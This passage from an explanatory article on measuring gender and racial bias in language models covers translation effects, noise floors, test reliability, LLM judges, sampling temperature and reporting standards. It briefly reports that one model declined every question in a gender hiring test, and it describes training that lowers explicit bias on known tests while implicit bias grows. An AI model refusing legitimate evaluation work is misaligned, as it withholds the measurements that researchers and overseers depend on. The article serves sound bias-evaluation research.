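Even the clear drops don't show that the models are less biased in Hindi. Item scores in the other languages were about as far from 0.5 as in English, so the models still had preferences. But they preferred the stereotype on partly different items, and the preferences cancelled out more in the average. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 after translation. Bad translations don't explain this, since the correlation was still only 0.27 for translations that a language model judged fully faithful. When another model reworded items within Hindi, the correlation was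 0.84, although those rewordings were slight. The Hindi scores were therefore reliable, but they didn't measure quite the same thing as the English ones.

### A noise floor for an entity count

The same idea works for counting characters. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model makes fewer engineers women when the request is in Hindi. They write four English prompts with the same meaning and four Hindi translations, and generate 300 stories from each with the same model version and settings. Women's shares of the engineers are:

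| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 74% | 67% | 71% | 70.5% |
| Hindi | 62% | 65% | 60% | 63% | 62.5% |

The other three English prompts differ from the first by 4, 3 and 1 points, an average of 2.7 points, which is the noise floor. The 8-point gap between the languages is three times as large. All four Hindi shares are also below all four English ones. Only 2 of the 70 ways to divide eight numbers into two groups of four completely separate the high numbers from the low ones, so a complete separation in either direction would happen by chance 2.9% of the time.

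The evaluator needs several translations of the prompt because a single wording can shift every story in the same direction. *Who Should Be Generated?* used one wording per language, so readers cannot compare its 25-point gap between English and Chinese prompts with the variation caused by wording alone.

The floor doesn't prove that wording matters. If two prompts both have a true share $p$, and each produces $n$ independent stories, the expected gap between their measured shares is about

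$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p=0.70$ and $n=300$ stories per prompt, chance alone would produce an average gap of 3.0 points, so it could account for the whole floor of 2.7. With 3,000 stories per prompt, the average gap from chance would be 0.9 points, and gaps averaging 2.7 would then suggest a real effect of wording.

Labelling also has to work in both languages. Hindi and Swahili pronouns don't mark gender, so a program that counts "he" and "she" in English has no direct equivalent in those languages.

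### Ten tests on the same models

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used their own rebuilt versions of the tests, with 12 to 40 items each. Eight of the tests detected bias, but they didn't agree on which models were more biased. Kendall's W, which is 1 when every test ranks the models in the same order, was 0.07 for these eight, below the 0.12 that random rankings would give on average.

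The tests' scores also differed in direction. Models favoured women when they had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, but followed male and female stereotypes when they invented personas or decided whom a pronoun referred to. Part of this difference comes from the common scale, which gave a positive score both for favouring men and for following stereotypes. A model can favour women and still follow stereotypes, as many do in their stories.

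Bias tests may rank models differently because the tests are unreliable, so Guey and colleagues split each test's items in half and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. No test's reliability exceeded 0.57, where 1 is perfect, and several were close to zero or negative. The researchers then added six older or weaker models, which should be easier to tell apart. The persona test's reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but the tests still ranked the models differently. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different things.

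That may well be true, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than they suggest. Two scores with reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ have an expected correlation of at most $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$, even if they measure the same thing. At least four of the five tests compared with the persona test remained unreliable. One of them reached a reliability of only 0.22, which limits its expected correlation with the persona test to about 0.40. Noise could therefore explain much of the disagreement.

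More items would help. To raise a test's reliability from $r$ to $r^*$, the evaluator must multiply its length by

$$k=\frac{r^*(1-r)}{r(1-r^*)}.$$

For the persona test on the original ten models, a target of 0.80 gives $k\approx6.2$, or 248 items instead of 40.

Other comparisons have also found that bias metrics disagree. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods rank models differently. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) found very low correlations between scores based on word probabilities and scores based on whether a model classifies one sentence as following from another. But the metric in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* correlated with most of the gender metrics it was compared with, on models from the era of BERT and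 GPT-2.

### Questionnaires and stereotyped completions

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure sexism and racism in people, and some researchers give the same questionnaires to language models. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave them to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

Reliability was mixed. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models kept their answers about as often as 150 American participants did. Reversing the answer options, which shouldn't affect the answers, changed them much more often. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, about as many as random answering would.

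As in people, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). This correlation was not enough to show that the questionnaires were valid. Jung and colleagues also had the models write reference letters for men and women, and recommend neighbourhoods to White and Black people moving to American cities. Models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias in these tasks, though the correlations ranged from weakly to strongly negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet it filled women's letters with phrases such as "warm and generous spirit". Within a model family, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but show more bias in their neighbourhood recommendations.

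Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers safety training that a request for a letter does not. The comparison covers only 16 models and one task per questionnaire, and the letters were scored with word lists, which can also be unreliable. Even so, it gives no support for using the questionnaires to predict bias in either task.

Pandey and Chhetri (2026) reached a similar conclusion, with weaker evidence, in a study of Nepali stereotypes. They wrote more than 2,400 pairs of English sentences about gender, ethnicity, caste and religion in Nepal, each with a stereotype and its opposite. Seven models rated their agreement with both sentences and completed the stereotypical sentence from its first six words. Depending on the settings, the models agreed more with the stereotype in 36% to 43% of pairs, but Pandey and Chhetri classed 74% to 75.5% of completions as stereotypical.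 Agreement predicted completion only weakly, and often negatively.

The completion figures are inconsistent with the stated rule, which counts a completion as stereotypical only if its similarity to the original stereotype is above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 74% of completions had passed, the average similarity would be at least 0.52 ($0.74\times0.7$). Pandey and Chhetri report an average of about 0.22, so they can't have applied the rule as described. The rule also measures shared vocabulary, so a completion that rejects a stereotype in similar words could count as repeating it.

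### Training that improves only the test

Developers can train a model to do well on a well-known type of question. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after training to follow human values. After this training, the model almost never agreed when asked directly whether Black people were related to negative words such as "revolver", but it made more stereotypical matches than before when asked to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites other work in which larger models also showed less explicit bias and more implicit bias.

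Two of the ten tests that Guey and colleagues ran may be further examples. The questions in BBQ describe situations too ambiguous to support an answer, and in BiasAsker the model has to compare groups. Nearly all the models now answer "unknown" or "equal", so neither test can distinguish one model from another. These answers are usually right, and the improvement may be real, but the same models showed bias on the other eight tests.

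A model may also have seen the test itself during training. Six of the 12 practitioners interviewed for *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* were uncomfortable with public benchmarks for this reason. Some used public benchmarks only as inspiration for private ones. An entity count is easier to update than a fixed set of questions, since an evaluator can write new prompts for other occupations and settings each time.

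### Language models as judges

Evaluators increasingly use one language model to score another's outputs. Like a sentiment classifier, such a judge can add bias. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 sentences in standard American English and the same sentences in African American English. The models inferred things about the writer, such as a likely job, and a judge scored each answer for bias from 1 to 10. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers averaged 4.2 for the standard sentences and 6.2 for the African American English ones.

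Ullasci and colleagues warn that their judge may share the stereotypes, and treat its scores as rough indicators. If the judge also associated "janitor" with African American English, it would give that answer too low a bias score. Counting the raw answers avoids this problem because it requires no judge. Asked to choose between janitor and software engineer, Claude Haiku picked janitor for 14 of the 15 sentences in African American English and 8 of the 15 in standard English.

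*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges are also susceptible to several kinds of bias unrelated to demographics. A judge's verdicts can also depend on how strictly it is told to apply the criteria. When Kumar had Claude Opus 5.5 check whether translations preserved a stereotype, it accepted 90% of a sample under a lenient reading of the criteria and 69% of the full set under a strict one. The judge prompt in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) states which of two candidates belongs to the privileged group. The paper acknowledges that this could prime the judge, but argues that it doesn't change which candidate a response favours. Because the prompt is published, others can test for priming by swapping the labels.

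Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Gan and colleagues had three models decide whether an explanation endorsed a stereotype. On a deliberately difficult sample, the majority verdict matched the final human label 76% of the time, and when all three models agreed, their verdict matched it 91% of the time. All three could still be more lenient towards stereotypes about some groups than others. Researchers can detect this with the matched-sentence check for sentiment classifiers, or by comparing human and automatic labels separately for each group.

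### Temperature and model updates

The sampling temperature can change a count even if the model stays the same. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model continues a story about an engineer with "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20%. At temperature $T$, the share of "she" becomes

$$\frac{0.8^{1/T}}{0.8^{1/T}+0.2^{1/T}},$$

which is 94% at $T=0.5$ and approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero. An audit at temperature zero would find only women, although users at the ordinary setting would meet a man in one story out of five. In longer texts, many earlier words influence the gender, so the effect is less regular.

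Temperature may also affect one measure but not another. In the Nepali study, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the share of pairs in which the stereotype got more agreement from 36% to 43%, while the completion rate barely changed. Evaluators can't always control temperature. For example, Claude Opus 4.8, the judge in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, doesn't accept a temperature setting.

Providers also update models, and Ullasci and colleagues caution that their results may not hold after an update. An evaluator can detect changes by running the same prompts twice on the old version and once on the new one, then checking whether results differ more between versions than between the two old runs.

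### A narrow score for a declared use

Guey and colleagues accept that a single audit can still detect bias and estimate its direction for the behaviour it tests, even if it can't show that one model is less biased than another in general.

A publisher might use a model to write short biographies of fictional scientists for a school textbook, run its own prompt 1,000 times and find that 8% of the scientists are women. This figure directly measures the behaviour the publisher cares about, so it doesn't need to correlate with a hiring test or a sexism questionnaire. The publisher can set a target, change the prompt and measure again. Testing its own prompt also addresses a complaint made by 11 of the 12 practitioners in the interviews, who said that public tests were not specific enough to their systems and uses.

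The score would lose this advantage if the publisher tested a different prompt from the one it uses, or if it advertised the result as proof that the model is fair. A general chatbot's declared use covers millions of different requests, so a score predicts what users see only if the tested prompts resemble theirs.

### What a report has to state

Another team needs the following information to repeat a bias probe and interpret the result:

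- the declared use, the behaviour measured, and the population chosen as comparator or target, with its date, categories and justification;
- the exact model version, the provider, the dates of the requests, the temperature and other sampling settings, and any system prompt;
- every prompt in full, in every language, with the number of outputs from each;
- the number of refusals, malformed outputs and unlabelled entities, separately for each prompt;
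- the extraction and labelling rules, including any judge's version and instructions, with error rates for each group;
- the formula for each statistic, its uncertainty, the noise floor, and the number of comparisons tried.

Studies need to report refusals separately from bias scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every question in Guey and colleagues' gender hiring test. Scoring those refusals as unbiased would reward a model for not answering, and leaving the model out would hide what may be the right response.

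The team also needs the code, because some mistakes produce believable results. Kumar reintroduced two labelling errors that are easy to make with public bias tests, including reading a dataset's stereotype labels backwards. The English score fell to 0.49 and no differences between languages remained reliable, so the faulty analysis looked like a valid finding of no effect.

An evaluator can expose such errors in an entity count by changing the data by a known amount. Suppose they rewrite 100 of 1,000 stories so that a male protagonist becomes a woman, then rerun the whole analysis. Women's share should rise by 10 percentage points. If it rises by only 7.5, the labeling is missing some of the change. A tool that correctly labels 80% of women and 95% of men would produce this result. If the share falls, someone has probably reversed the labels.

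Finally, the report should come with the raw outputs. Nobody can generate them again once a provider retires the model, but with the saved outputs other researchers can still relabel the characters, choose another comparator or correct a faulty formula.
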